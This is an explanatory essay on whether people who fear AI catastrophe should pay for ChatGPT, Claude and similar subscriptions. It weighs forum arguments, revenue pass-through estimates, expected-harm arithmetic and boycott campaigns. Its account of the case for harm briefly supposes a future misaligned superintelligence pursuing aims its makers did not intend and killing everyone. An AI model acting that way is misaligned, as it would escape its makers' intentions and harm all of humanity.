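# Whether people worried about AI risk should pay for ChatGPT, Claude and other AI models

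## What is being paid for, and who argues about it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Most individuals who pay these frontier companies buy a monthly subscription, which gives them fuller use of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Since early 2023, a small group of customers and would-be customers has been arguing over whether to pay. They think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction, and they suspect that their money brings it closer. They argue mainly on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), and on some personal blogs.

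People worried about AI risk can respond in several ways. They can withhold payment from all frontier companies, while perhaps still using the free products, or abstain from using the models altogether. A milder option is to switch their payment to a company that seems more responsible. Some people keep paying and offset the payment by donating to AI safety work, which tries to make advanced AI less dangerous. Others want a boycott, an organised refusal by many people to buy from a company, to harm it or change its conduct.

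### From one plan to a ladder of prices

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 as a free product. The first paid version, ChatGPT Plus, followed in February 2023 at $20 a month. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT Plus* (2023), promised access at peak times, faster responses and priority access to new features, but not a better model. By mid-March, *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (Ladish, 2023) described the $20 as the price of access to GPT-4, OpenAI's new and much stronger model. From then on, subscribers were buying capability as well as convenience. The forum argument began at about the same time.

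In December 2024 OpenAI added a more expensive tier, ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, reported that it included unlimited access to the company's most powerful models, among them an improved o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) later gave a US price of $8 for a basic plan and announced a test of advertisements on that plan and on the free tier, which has tighter limits. Plus and Pro would stay free of advertisements. By the spring of 2026 Pro also had a $100 version, and in October 2026 OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed a new one at $500. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* still gives a price of $20 for Plus, more than three and a half years after its launch.

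Anthropic charges similar prices for Claude. It lists four plans for individuals, and AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*, a guide from a software vendor, puts the paid ones at $20, $100 and $200 a month.

| US price per month, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Free | Free |
| $8 | Go | none |
| $20 | Plus | Pro |
| $100 | Pro 100 | Max |
| $200 | Pro 200 | Ultra |
| $500 | Pro 500 | none |

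Above $20, the extra money mostly buys more use and more speed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5X usage limits for Codex* reports that in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a Plus subscriber could send GPT-5.4 between 20 and 100 messages every five hours, and a $100 subscriber between 200 and 1,000. That is ten times the use for five times the price, partly because of a temporary doubling of the allowance. The $500 plan adds a mode called Ultrafast, which uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate.

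The amount of usage a given price buys also changes. In September 2026, OpenAI told subscribers that it would cut the allowance on its $200 plan. A month later, it cancelled the cut and doubled the allowance for coding and other work on its $100 and $500 plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. According to an older version of Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?*, the company's $200 plan came with 20 times the usage of its $20 plan. AI Toolbox gives ten times the weekly usage for the current $200 plan, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

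A subscription does not cover the API, which lets other software use a model. OpenAI bills for that separately, based on how much text the model processes. Paying also does not keep a subscriber's conversations private from the company's researchers. OpenAI may use them to improve its models unless the subscriber opts out, which matters to people who worry about contributing data as well as money.

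A Plus subscriber pays OpenAI $240 a year, and a subscriber to the largest plan pays $6,000. The forum arguments are mostly about the smaller sum. Anyone who applies their conclusions to the $200 or $500 a month plans has to account for 10 or 25 times as much money.

### Customers who fear the product

LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum about how to reason well. Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and his view has helped make AI risk one of the forum's main subjects. The EA Forum is the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank AI among the gravest threats. The two forums share some readers, and both have readers who work in AI safety or donate to it.

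People who worry about AI risk fear the success of the product they are buying, which is unusual even among customers who dislike the company they buy from. Each new model is more useful to them than the last, but they also see it as a step towards something that may end in disaster. Ladish said in March 2023 that language models help people learn, write and do research, and that the rapid development of huge models is extremely dangerous. In the LessWrong question *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?*, the asker saw paying as "a perfect way to be a raindrop in a dangerous flood". But the asker also found GPT-4 valuable at work and was considering a career in AI safety, where familiarity with language models would help. Paying for a model might therefore help someone work on the risk that worries them.

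The people who start these threads often use the models. Ladish planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over two years. Michael Dickens, whose estimate of the harm is discussed below, subscribes to Claude. Nick Laing, who asked in 2026 whether it was time to boycott ChatGPT, disclosed that his health organisation had received free API credits for OpenAI's models and still used one in a tool for clinical decisions. Abstainers also take part. Alexei answered the LessWrong question *How should one feel morally about using chatbots* by saying that he didn't use ChatGPT or anything like it and planned to keep it that way. In the same thread, Thomas Kwa called using chatbots, and feeling fine about it, a "no-brainer".

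The disagreement stems from a suspicion that paying for AI models could help cause a catastrophe. *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (Dickens, 2025) argues that revenue from LLMs (large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) raises a company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole firm. A higher valuation lets the company raise more capital, and it spends some of that on more powerful systems. Dickens expects that the companies will eventually build a superintelligent AI, and that it will have a good chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and of then killing everyone.

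On this account, the subscriber's money makes the dangerous system arrive slightly sooner, which is harmful if safety research needs the time. Ladish thought it did, and he gave half of his donation to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in the hope that regulation might give researchers longer to solve the problem.

Some versions of the argument apply even to people who don't pay. A commenter on Ladish's post, TheoC, was surprised that more people did not object to using ChatGPT even for free, since conversations supply training data and heavy use encourages investment. Dickens leaned the same way in a February 2026 comment, though he was unsure. He reasoned that a free account costs the company money but also adds to the usage figures that help it attract investors. Another commenter replied that free users who never upgrade lower the share of users who pay, which investors also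 watch. Some people also doubt the first steps of the argument. Brendan Long, for example, thinks the large companies can already raise whatever they need. Whether the argument holds for a single payment has to be estimated.

### The threads

The argument has come in bursts, with different triggers. In March 2023 the trigger was a new kind of purchase. In May and June 2024 it was OpenAI's conduct. McCluskey (2024), in *Boycott OpenAI*, cancelled his subscription in protest at what he called the company's lack of ethics, but doubted that a boycott would draw enough attention to influence it. The follow-up, *OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, was more hopeful and outlined a petition to combine individual cancellations. By February 2026 people outside the forums were taking the lead. Laing (2026), in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, relayed a LinkedIn post in which the historian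 Rutger Bregman urged readers to join a public campaign that already claimed hundreds of thousands of supporters.

These are the main threads. Dates without a day are approximate, and some are inferred from the models and events the posters mention.

| Date | Forum | Thread |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 or later | LessWrong | *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?*: whether to pay $20 a month and give the same again to MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk |
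| 16 March 2023 | EA Forum | Ladish offsets two years of ChatGPT Plus with $240 each to GovAI and MIRI |
| 2023, after Ladish's post | EA Forum | A list of three points for and three against boycotting paid ChatGPT, without a verdict |
| 2023 or later | LessWrong | *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*: whether aversion is right even if one person's use changes nothing |
| Late 2023 | LessWrong | A question about how to use AI without adding to the risk; the answers discuss free, older and open-weight models (those whose makers publish the trained parameters) |
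| May 2024 | EA Forum | Two threads on whether to go on supporting OpenAI, at a time when safety-minded staff were leaving it |
| 18 June 2024 | LessWrong | McCluskey cancels his OpenAI subscription and gives his reasons |
| After mid-June 2024 | LessWrong | *OpenAI Boycott Revisit*: a petition in which each signer chooses the conditions for ending the boycott |
| Uncertain | LessWrong | A proposal to use only older models, so as not to add to demand for new ones |
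| 4 October 2025 | EA Forum | Dickens estimates an offset of $0.87 in donations for each $1 of subscription |
| 25 February 2026 | EA Forum | Laing asks whether the public boycott of ChatGPT deserves energy or money |

Threads like these are good evidence of which arguments people made and which objections they met. The exchanges are often direct. When Ladish guessed that GovAI was not short of money, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied the next day that it was funding-constrained, meaning it would do more with more money.

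They are much weaker evidence of how many people acted. Some of the statements are only plans: Ladish had decided to donate, and Dickens thought that he would start. Others are reports that nobody can check. One commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* reported cancelling too, and another reported trying Claude because of the post and now mostly preferring it. In Laing's thread, Hazem Hassan wrote that the discussion, together with public statements by Anthropic and by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had convinced him to move from ChatGPT Plus to Claude's $20 plan. A handful of such remarks isn't enough to estimate a rate, because people who read a thread and change nothing have little reason to post in it, and people who cancel but resubscribe months later have even less.

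Laing's post had 101 points on the EA Forum, Ladish's 76 and Dickens's 19, but these votes don't measure how many readers refuse to pay, since a reader can think a post worth reading and still keep the subscription it questions. The forums also don't represent everyone who refuses to pay. SamiM, a commenter under Laing's post, had the impression that many supporters of the ChatGPT boycott object to language models in general, over art or water use rather than extinction.

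QuitGPT, the campaign's website, showed about 1.2 million participants in late February 2026, but that total may overstate the number of cancellations. Andreas Jessen, another commenter in Laing's thread, noticed that it appeared to count anyone who had ticked any box on the site's form, and only one of the several boxes was for having cancelled a subscription.

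## Estimating what one subscription changes

A Plus subscriber's $240 a year is a tiny part of OpenAI's income. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2023. Later figures are much higher but come from press reports. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources.

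| Plan | Paid per year | Share of $20 billion | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 a month | $240 | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 290 million |
| $200 a month | $2,400 | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 29 million |
| $500 a month | $6,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 12 million |

Counting people instead of dollars gives a similar answer. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced more than 50 million consumer subscribers at the end of February, so one cancellation removed about one in 50 million subscribers. Earlier counts were lower, at 20 million in Fortune (2025) and 35 million in Sherwood News' *OpenAI eyes 220 million paid subscribers by 2030, The Information reports*. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reported that OpenAI expected a cheaper plan with advertisements to bring in most of the growth. If that happens, a head count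 will understate the contribution of a $20 subscriber, who pays two and a half times as much as an $8 subscriber.

In 2023 the same $240 was about one part in 8 million of OpenAI's revenue. Ladish thought even then that $20 a month was not much to a company spending hundreds of millions on training, "but it is something". The subscription's share of revenue has since fallen at least tenfold, but it would still do as much harm as before if a company ten times the size does ten times the damage.

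### Whether the company would miss the money

Brendan Long, answering the LessWrong question about how to feel about chatbots, argued that even paid use adds nothing to the resources going into more capable AI. He said the big companies are not limited by funding, and that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell a billion dollars' worth of stock. His $20 a month probably increases the price buyers would pay for that stock, so OpenAI can raise the same billion by selling a slightly smaller share of the company. This benefits existing shareholders, whose stakes are diluted less, but doesn't change how much OpenAI spends.

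In February 2026, for example, OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The $110 billion was more than five times OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025, and it bought the investors about 13% of the company. If OpenAI had been worth a few thousand dollars less, it would still have raised $110 billion, and the investors would have received a very slightly larger share.

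Long's conclusion depends on the company deciding how much money to raise and then selling whatever share of itself that requires. Dickens assumes roughly the reverse, that AI companies raise 5% to 20% of their valuation, so a higher valuation brings in more money to spend. He could see arguments that a dollar of revenue raises the valuation "hardly at all" and arguments that it raises it a lot, and he chose $7 as a middle figure. With these assumptions, a dollar from a subscriber leads to between $0.35 and $1.40 of extra spending. Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of 36 times its revenue, which would make the range $1.80 to $7.20. Dickens looked briefly for evidence on how funding scales with revenue and found nothing useful.

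The dispute is over the pass-through, the extra spending that follows from one extra dollar of revenue. Long puts it at about zero and Dickens at around one. A commenter replying to *Jacob Watts's Quick takes* on the EA Forum would treat it as exactly one, as if the company had found a $20 bill on the ground, but admitted to not having thought about it much.

OpenAI's account of its finances suggests that the pass-through is above zero. Friar wrote that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation" (compute is the chips and data centres that AI runs on). She added that OpenAI commits capital in stages, as demand appears. Her remarks should be discounted slightly because investors like to hear that spending follows demand. She was also describing total revenue, and didn't address how the company would respond to an extra $240.

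A commenter in one of the EA Forum's May 2024 threads made the related objection that AI companies have to persuade investors their products will one day earn back the cost of training, and that investors would lose interest if everybody used the free version. The commenter therefore preferred to say that a subscriber raises OpenAI's "real and perceived" ability to make money by one divided by the number of subscribers. On this view, a subscription matters more as evidence that somebody will pay than for the $20 itself.

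Investors and their advisers do look for that evidence. In October 2025, Fortune reported, two Deutsche Bank analysts used payment data from five European countries to warn that "the poster child for the AI boom" might be struggling to find new paying subscribers. In the post that Laing relayed, Rutger Bregman said that investors watch OpenAI's subscriber numbers "like hawks". OpenAI still closed its $110 billion round four months after the analysts' warning, but subscriptions were growing again by then. OpenAI said that January and February 2026 were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. The round is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to a real fall in subscriptions, and there is no direct evidence.

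### Crates of chickens and rounds of funding

The one-in-N framing divides the combined effect of all N subscribers evenly among them. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is legitimate, mostly using the example of buying meat.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) rejects dividing the total benefit equally among everyone who contributed. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person appears to do more good by staying than by leaving to save someone else who will otherwise die. This is wrong, because the 25 would have lived anyway. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, compares what happens with what would have happened without the act.

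But Kagan thinks that considering probabilities leads to nearly the same answer. He imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for a whole crate. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer and die. On average, that is one more chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for each bird sold.

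More generally, suppose n people each buy something, one of the purchases triggers a total harm B, and the buyers share a total benefit g equally. A buyer who has no idea which purchase is the trigger should expect a net result of g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit. The size of the crate doesn't affect this result, because a bigger crate makes the trigger rarer and the harm larger in the same proportion.

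Someone in the thread *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?* told a similar story about OpenAI. An extra $60 a quarter might just push quarterly revenue up to the next round number, which might encourage a team member to work slightly harder on making models more capable.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that buyers usually know more than Kagan allows. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month for years. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, so should expect to cause one. But anyone who has seen Richard's sales history knows he is very unlikely to sell exactly 18,001 this month, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close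 to zero.

The distance between current sales and the nearest tipping point therefore matters most. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains resemble Richard's business more than Kagan's butcher, because every stage has some slack, such as meat that passes its date and ends up as dog food. As long as the slack is reliable, it absorbs a single purchase before the farmer sees any change in demand. He likewise argues that switching off the lights at home reduces the expected output of power stations by essentially nothing.

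Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, answer him with data on chicken production. They argue that the data show eating many chickens has effects that are far from negligible, and that eating one therefore ordinarily does too. The second step is hard to reject. The effect of 100,000 purchases is the sum of what each adds in turn, so if the total is large, the purchases cannot all add nothing. A buyer who believes their own purchase adds nothing needs some reason to think it is one of the exceptions. The amount of slack isn't fixed either, because a shop decides how much spare stock to keep by looking at what it has sold.

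AI companies fit this model only partly. The effect of buying a subscription is less likely to get lost along the way than the effect of buying a chicken, because the billing system records every payment and there is no unsold stock to absorb the change. But the effect can still disappear later, when investors decide how much to invest. They negotiate in billions, and most of them would presumably have invested the same amount in February if OpenAI's revenue had been a few hundred dollars lower. Long in effect claims that investors' enthusiasm is a large and reliable buffer against lost revenue.

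The weak point in that claim is "reliable". Richard's customers can be confident because his sales have stayed in a narrow band for years. OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, so if investors or managers respond to revenue milestones, the company keeps passing them, and one subscriber affects when it reaches each one. Annualised revenue rose by about $14 billion between 2024 and 2025, or roughly $240 every half second. A Plus subscription, at $240 a year, would therefore bring each milestone forward by about half a second, and cancelling would delay it by the same amount.

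Half a second may still change nothing, since a board that meets monthly won't meet half a second sooner. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky's distinction between an extremely small chance of making a difference and a chance of making only a tiny difference. A subscription seems to involve both, since it might conceivably tip a large decision and might also leave OpenAI with slightly more to spend on its next order of chips.

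Nobody has measured the pass-through, but a rough estimate is possible. When capital is plentiful, Long is probably close to right. But when investors pull back, a company that spends more than it earns has to fund itself from revenue, so each dollar of lost revenue cuts its spending by a dollar. If there is a one in ten chance of that happening, the expected pass-through is about a tenth or more. That is lower than Dickens assumes, but much too high to treat the payment as having no effect.

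Some people think that estimating what one subscription changes is the wrong approach. Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a harm without making a difference to it. That would give a buyer a reason to refuse, whatever the estimated effects of the purchase.

### A minute chance of an enormous harm

People usually answer "my $20 is a drop in the ocean" by multiplying the probability of harm by its size. The EA Forum user adekcz, who announced a cancellation in May 2024, accepted that $20 a month has only a very small probability of leading to unsafe AI. But the harm could be human extinction or worse, so the expected harm may still be large. By this logic, adekcz wrote, sending money to OpenAI might be "by far the most horrific act" that many people regularly commit. The commenter with the $60 a quarter reasoned similarly,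 supposing that the payment raises the risk by 0.00000001% and multiplying that by all the people who might ever exist.

That percentage was hypothetical, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that OpenAI's $20 billion of revenue raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, that every dollar contributes equally, and that the pass-through is one. Then $240, the price of a year of Plus, raises the chance by a little over one in ten billion. With about eight billion people alive, that is about one expected death per year of subscription, which would be far too much harm to justify paying for help with emails.

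Modest changes to the assumptions shrink the figure. With a pass-through of a tenth, the expected harm is a tenth of a death. If the revenue also adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk instead of a whole one, the expected harm falls to a thousandth of a death. If Long is right and the pass-through is zero, the expected harm is zero too, however bad extinction would be. Counting people who might live in the future raises the figure in proportion to their number. If extinction would prevent 80 trillion future lives, ten thousand times the number of people alive now, one expected death becomes about ten thousand expected lost lives.

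The share, one in 83 million, is the least controversial number in the calculation. People disagree about what the pass-through is, how much of the risk to blame on revenue, and whom to count. Their estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand, or of a billion, even if they accept every figure OpenAI has published.

The estimate also assumes that every dollar contributes equally, but a company's last dollar may buy less progress than its first. Dickens's model measures the harm in donations and uses ranges instead of single figures. Its mean is more than fourteen times its median because most of the expected harm comes from unlikely cases where a payment matters a lot. A subscription's likely effect is therefore much less worrying than its average effect.

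The multiplication also doesn't establish whether paying raises or lowers the risk. A one in ten billion chance that paying *prevents* extinction would exactly cancel the expected harm, and people have proposed ways in which it might. The same calculation applies to buying an Nvidia graphics card to play games, since Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's February round and a little of the buyer's money therefore goes towards frontier AI. Acting on a tiny probability of a vast harm requires a reason to think that the harm is more likely than the equivalent benefit.

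There is such a reason in the case of paying OpenAI. Revenue helps a company buy chips, and more chips help it train stronger models sooner. A commenter under *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* said that to scale up, the company needs more data, more work it can automate, more profitable uses and more hardware. Subscribers help pay for the hardware, and serving them is one of the profitable uses. Each of these steps is ordinary business, whereas most arguments that paying helps rely on at least one step that isn't.

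### Whether paying could slow a company down

A commenter in the GPT-4 thread told two of those stories and called the first "somewhat galaxy-brained", forum slang for reasoning too clever to trust. In the first, a company with a profitable product has less reason to hurry. If GPT-4 already earned billions, OpenAI's executives might be reluctant to spend billions more, and risk a safety disaster or a public scandal, to train GPT-5 as soon as possible.

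OpenAI trained GPT-5 while its revenue was growing quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, its revenue grew tenfold and its computing capacity more than ninefold, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Much of that capacity serves customers rather than training models, and we can't know what OpenAI would have done with less money. It might have taken bigger risks to impress investors. But Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, says that better models attract more customers, whose payments fund more computing power. Extra revenue might let a company with no competitors slow down, but OpenAI's customers can switch to Claude in a few minutes, so OpenAI risks losing them if it does.

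In the LessWrong discussion of McCluskey's boycott post, a commenter passed on a rumour that OpenAI sometimes loses money when it answers requests. If so, a customer who wanted to hurt the company might do better to keep the subscription and use it heavily. Another commenter replied that OpenAI wouldn't serve those requests unless it gained by doing so. To make OpenAI lose money on purpose, a customer would have to know its business better than it does and pick out the requests that are a net loss.

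This reply seems right about customers in general, since a company can lose money on a request and still gain a habitual user, some training data or a better growth figure to show investors. It is weaker for a single heavy user. With a flat monthly price, the company needs to make money on the plan as a whole, which it can do while losing money on the people who use the plan most. *The Subsidy Era* (kamilkrauspe, 2026) makes this point about light users, who consume far less than they pay for. It is one person's slide deck with estimated figures, so it can't show how large the losses on heavy users are.

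It does list several changes from the spring of 2026 that look like attempts to limit them. OpenAI began charging users of paid Codex plans by the amount of text processed instead of the number of messages, and GitHub announced usage-based billing for all plans of its coding assistant. Most subscribers aren't heavy users, and those who set out to be unprofitable are trying to exploit a loophole that companies can see and are closing.

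Bregman's figure that OpenAI spends $3 for every $1 it earns doesn't help the argument much, because it covers the whole company. A business can make money on each customer and still lose money overall if it spends enough on training the next model. In that case, a new subscriber reduces the loss.

In the commenter's second story, labelled "even more galaxy-brained", so many people pay for ChatGPT that OpenAI runs short of computing capacity and has to raise its prices, or at least delay cutting them. Some outside research on making AI more capable, which needs a lot of API use, then becomes too expensive. A similar argument would apply inside the company, because chips used to serve subscribers aren't available to train new models.

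Heavy demand could plausibly hold up some research for a few weeks or months, because compute is scarce. Friar called it "the scarcest resource in AI" and believed that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of it. But she also wrote that OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines, so an hour of computing for a subscriber's chats doesn't take a full hour away from training. OpenAI also responds to shortages by buying more compute. In February 2026, alongside the $110 billion, it announced 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity dedicated to serving users and another 2 gigawatts for training.

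## Refusing on principle or as an example to others

Some people would refuse to pay even if they were certain that their $20 changed nothing. The LessWrong user who asked how to feel morally about chatbots accepted that one person's use probably has very little effect, but still felt "a strong sense of disdain" for them. To explain the feeling, the user compared it to how you would feel if the best restaurant in town were run by someone who had killed your family and got away with it. Most people wouldn't eat there, even though doing so would have no bad consequences.

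Thomas Kwa replied that the analogy fails because OpenAI built ChatGPT recklessly, without malice. Someone responded that most people would also avoid the restaurant if its owner had killed the family through recklessness. That seems right, since few people would eat at a restaurant owned by a drunk driver who had killed their children.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that the family is already dead, and staying away is a way to be loyal to them, whereas the catastrophe the asker fears hasn't happened and may never happen. A closer case would be a restaurant whose owner drives home drunk every night but hasn't hit anyone yet. Many people would avoid it too, but some would go if they thought they could talk him into taking a taxi, and anyone who believed he was sober would have no reason to stay away. So the disdain is only as well founded as the belief that the companies are being reckless.

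Kwa also had practical reasons for using chatbots. They made him several percent more productive, over a billion people used them, and he thought a boycott was neither feasible nor close to the best way to help the world. These reasons would not persuade somebody who refuses on principle. Alexei, who abstains altogether, called the appeal to productivity "laughable and ironic" given the possible long-term consequences.

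### Abstaining as vegans do

Alexei compared his choice to the one most vegans make. He regards it as a moral decision about how to live, and he doesn't want to be militant about it. He wrote that everyone around him uses ChatGPT and that he still loves them. His main reason was that basic morality forbids engaging with a technology that might turn out so badly, though he also appealed to effects, saying that consumer choices are all the leverage an individual has.

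Some people with other worries about AI also refuse on principle. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), written by an academic, adopts the view from an essay by William J. Bowman that adding to the AI industry's power is unethical because the industry uses that power to cause harm. This includes harm far less severe than extinction, such as companies pushing "slop" into every tool. The academic is now in the minority at work and does not claim to have arguments that would persuade colleagues.

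A vegetarian in the LessWrong thread about paying for GPT-4 wrote that some people need to refuse to take part in harming animals, whether or not decades of abstinence have affected the supply chain. But the commenter cared less about principle when it came to AI, because "a moral stance means nothing in a world where we lose". The commenter called vegetarianism "Aristotelian", presumably meaning that it concerns what sort of person to be, and described reducing the risk of extinction as a "cold calculation".

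The commenter is partly right. A campaign against factory farming can partly succeed, and a vegetarian refuses meat in a world that is slowly getting better or worse, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to look back on who had refused. But the restaurant story also takes place after the worst has happened, and the disdain is still there. If that intuition is sound, losing doesn't make a stance worthless. The commenter's remark is more convincing as a ranking of priorities. If refusing to pay made a catastrophe even slightly more likely, very few people would think that staying uninvolved was worth the added risk. But if refusing makes no difference to the risk, the remark gives no reason to pay.

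The vegan comparison is weaker in two other ways. Animals suffer and die to produce the meat a customer buys, whereas most people in this debate fear later AI systems rather than today's chatbots. Someone who objects only to funding those later systems could also use a model without paying and have much less to feel guilty about, though this would still violate Alexei's principle.

Refusing may also leave people less able to reduce AI risk. A commenter under *Why not just boycott LLMs?* imagined a world where cooking meat is one of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs. Someone there who cared about animals might do more good by eating enough meat to stay good at the job, and spending the income and free time on changing the system. Another comment said that chatbots are so useful, and so easy to use secretly, that at most 1% to 10% of people would stick to a boycott, and that those people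 would be worse placed to work on AI safety. The percentages are a guess, and the argument only works for people who put the extra money or time into the cause.

### Sacrifice and credibility

Another reason to refuse is that other people might notice. The 2023 EA Forum post that listed three points on each side called this "sacrificial signalling" and put it second, after the direct contribution to P(doom), the forums' term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In an imagined conversation, a friend asks whether you have signed up for the new ChatGPT. You say you decided against it, and the friend asks why on earth not. That gives you an opening to talk about the danger, and the sacrifice makes you more credible. The third point was historical precedent: animal rights activists are usually vegan or vegetarian, and some climate activists don't fly.

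The author gave several reasons against a boycott: systemic change matters far more than personal change, publicising one's refusal could distract from research and lobbying, and boycotters might understand AI less well and would lose a way of earning more money to donate.

The imagined conversation depends on the friend finding the refusal strange, which was plausible in early 2023. Since then, people have come to associate refusing AI with other motives. Fast Company's *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution* (2025) relayed one friend's report that antipathy to AI had become common on dating profiles, where not using it counts as a "green flag". Someone who hears that an acquaintance doesn't pay for ChatGPT may now assume the reason is concern for artists, water use or personal taste. The article also warned that companies are building a market niche for people who hate the technology,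 and doubted that showy declarations of purity achieve much.

One commenter under the 2023 list thought a boycott's power was mainly symbolic and that only giving up language models entirely would have that effect, since cancelling one paid plan while using the free version isn't much of a sacrifice. This commenter wanted the public to see "engaged and thoughtful users" demanding responsibility, and feared that a boycott would look like a weak protest by "panicky luddites". Another asked whether the boycotters also planned to give up Windows, since the real money was in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models.

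A commenter, Sanjay, thought the case for a boycott would be stronger if there were a coherent grassroots activist movement for AI safety that recruited people and lobbied decision-makers. The author agreed and found it odd that there wasn't one. Someone else explained that many effective altruists have an "ugh field" around activism, meaning they habitually avoid thinking about it. This person first pictured an activist as someone who held false and often extreme beliefs, was aggressively partisan, and was more performative than effective.

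The same commenter then made the better argument that, of a hundred thousand AI activists, perhaps a few hundred would understand how their activism was supposed to reduce the risk. The rest would think AI is bad for reasons that varied wildly in quality. Such a crowd might be able to change policy, but even the policy experts didn't yet know which changes to ask for.

The post's author knew other activists, who understood their issue well and had clear goals. The author also suggested that making the public aware of the risk might be a sufficient goal. The commenter wasn't sure, because some people had argued that awareness tends to make people race to build advanced AI, and gave OpenAI as an example.

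The movement that Sanjay found missing soon appeared. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, the group announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, on 5 May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) described two groups that faced questions after an attack on Sam Altman, a downside of activism that the 2023 discussion hadn't considered. Attitudes on the EA Forum seem to have changed less. When Laing raised the idea of a boycott there in February 2026, he said effective altruists "seem a bit allergic" to boycotts.

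### Campaigners who fly

Climate activists are the usual example of credibility through sacrifice. The subject came up when Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, criticised people for hesitating to pay for ChatGPT. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he argued that AI safety researchers' subscriptions bring OpenAI a negligible amount of money, so the worry is really about what subscribing signals and how it affects norms. He thought a norm against paying was bad for people whose work is to understand AI, and asked, "Can you imagine hacker culture developing amongst people who were boycotting computers?"

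A commenter answered that the climate activists they knew often don't fly, drive or eat meat. These activists rarely mention it, the commenter said, but their position is more convincing because opponents who challenge them in public have no personal failing to attack. Ngo said that showing integrity through one's lifestyle was a nicer name for virtue signalling. He admired it as a display of unselfishness, but wrote that groups trying to do good often pick a virtue loosely connected with good results and signal it until the connection is gone. The commenter saw a spectrum, from people who sign a petition and tell everyone online to people who make many small sacrifices and hardly talk about them.

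If the commenter is right about the quiet activists, their sacrifice persuades few people directly, because few know about it. Its main benefit is to protect them from an easy criticism. That is a smaller benefit than the 2023 list claimed, and it goes mainly to people who argue in public. An accountant who worries about AI but never discusses it gains almost no credibility by cancelling.

Ngo's objection applies best to researchers, who need to know what the models can do. It also applies better to people who avoid AI models entirely than to those who only refuse to pay for them, since people with free accounts still use the technology. The commenter made a similar point about Ngo's comparison with the Amish, saying that refusing to fund one company is very different from giving up modern technology.

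The climate comparison fails because the two groups of campaigners ask different things of other people. Many climate campaigners want the public to fly less, so they seem to exempt themselves from their own rule when they fly. In *What is the risk level above which you'd be OK with pausing*, a PauseAI supporter argued that a pause in AI development, unlike climate policy, doesn't require anyone to make big sacrifices. That may be too optimistic, since a pause would deny people whatever good the next models might do, but they wouldn't have to give up the models they already have.

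### The charge of hypocrisy

PauseAI's rules reflect this difference. Its FAQ says the group wants to ban only more powerful general systems, until someone knows how to make them safe and they are under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would remain legal. The group doesn't think current models threaten humanity's existence, and expects that most of the next ones won't either. Soares and Yudkowsky likewise answer no in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, and say the worry is about forthcoming advances.

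PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* lets members use AI models for research and for developing ideas. It tells them not to publish AI-generated content as their own, especially images and videos, because critics could easily call them hypocrites, even though the group isn't against AI as such. This rule, from a movement that was supposed to strengthen the case for a boycott, is about appearances and doesn't mention payment.

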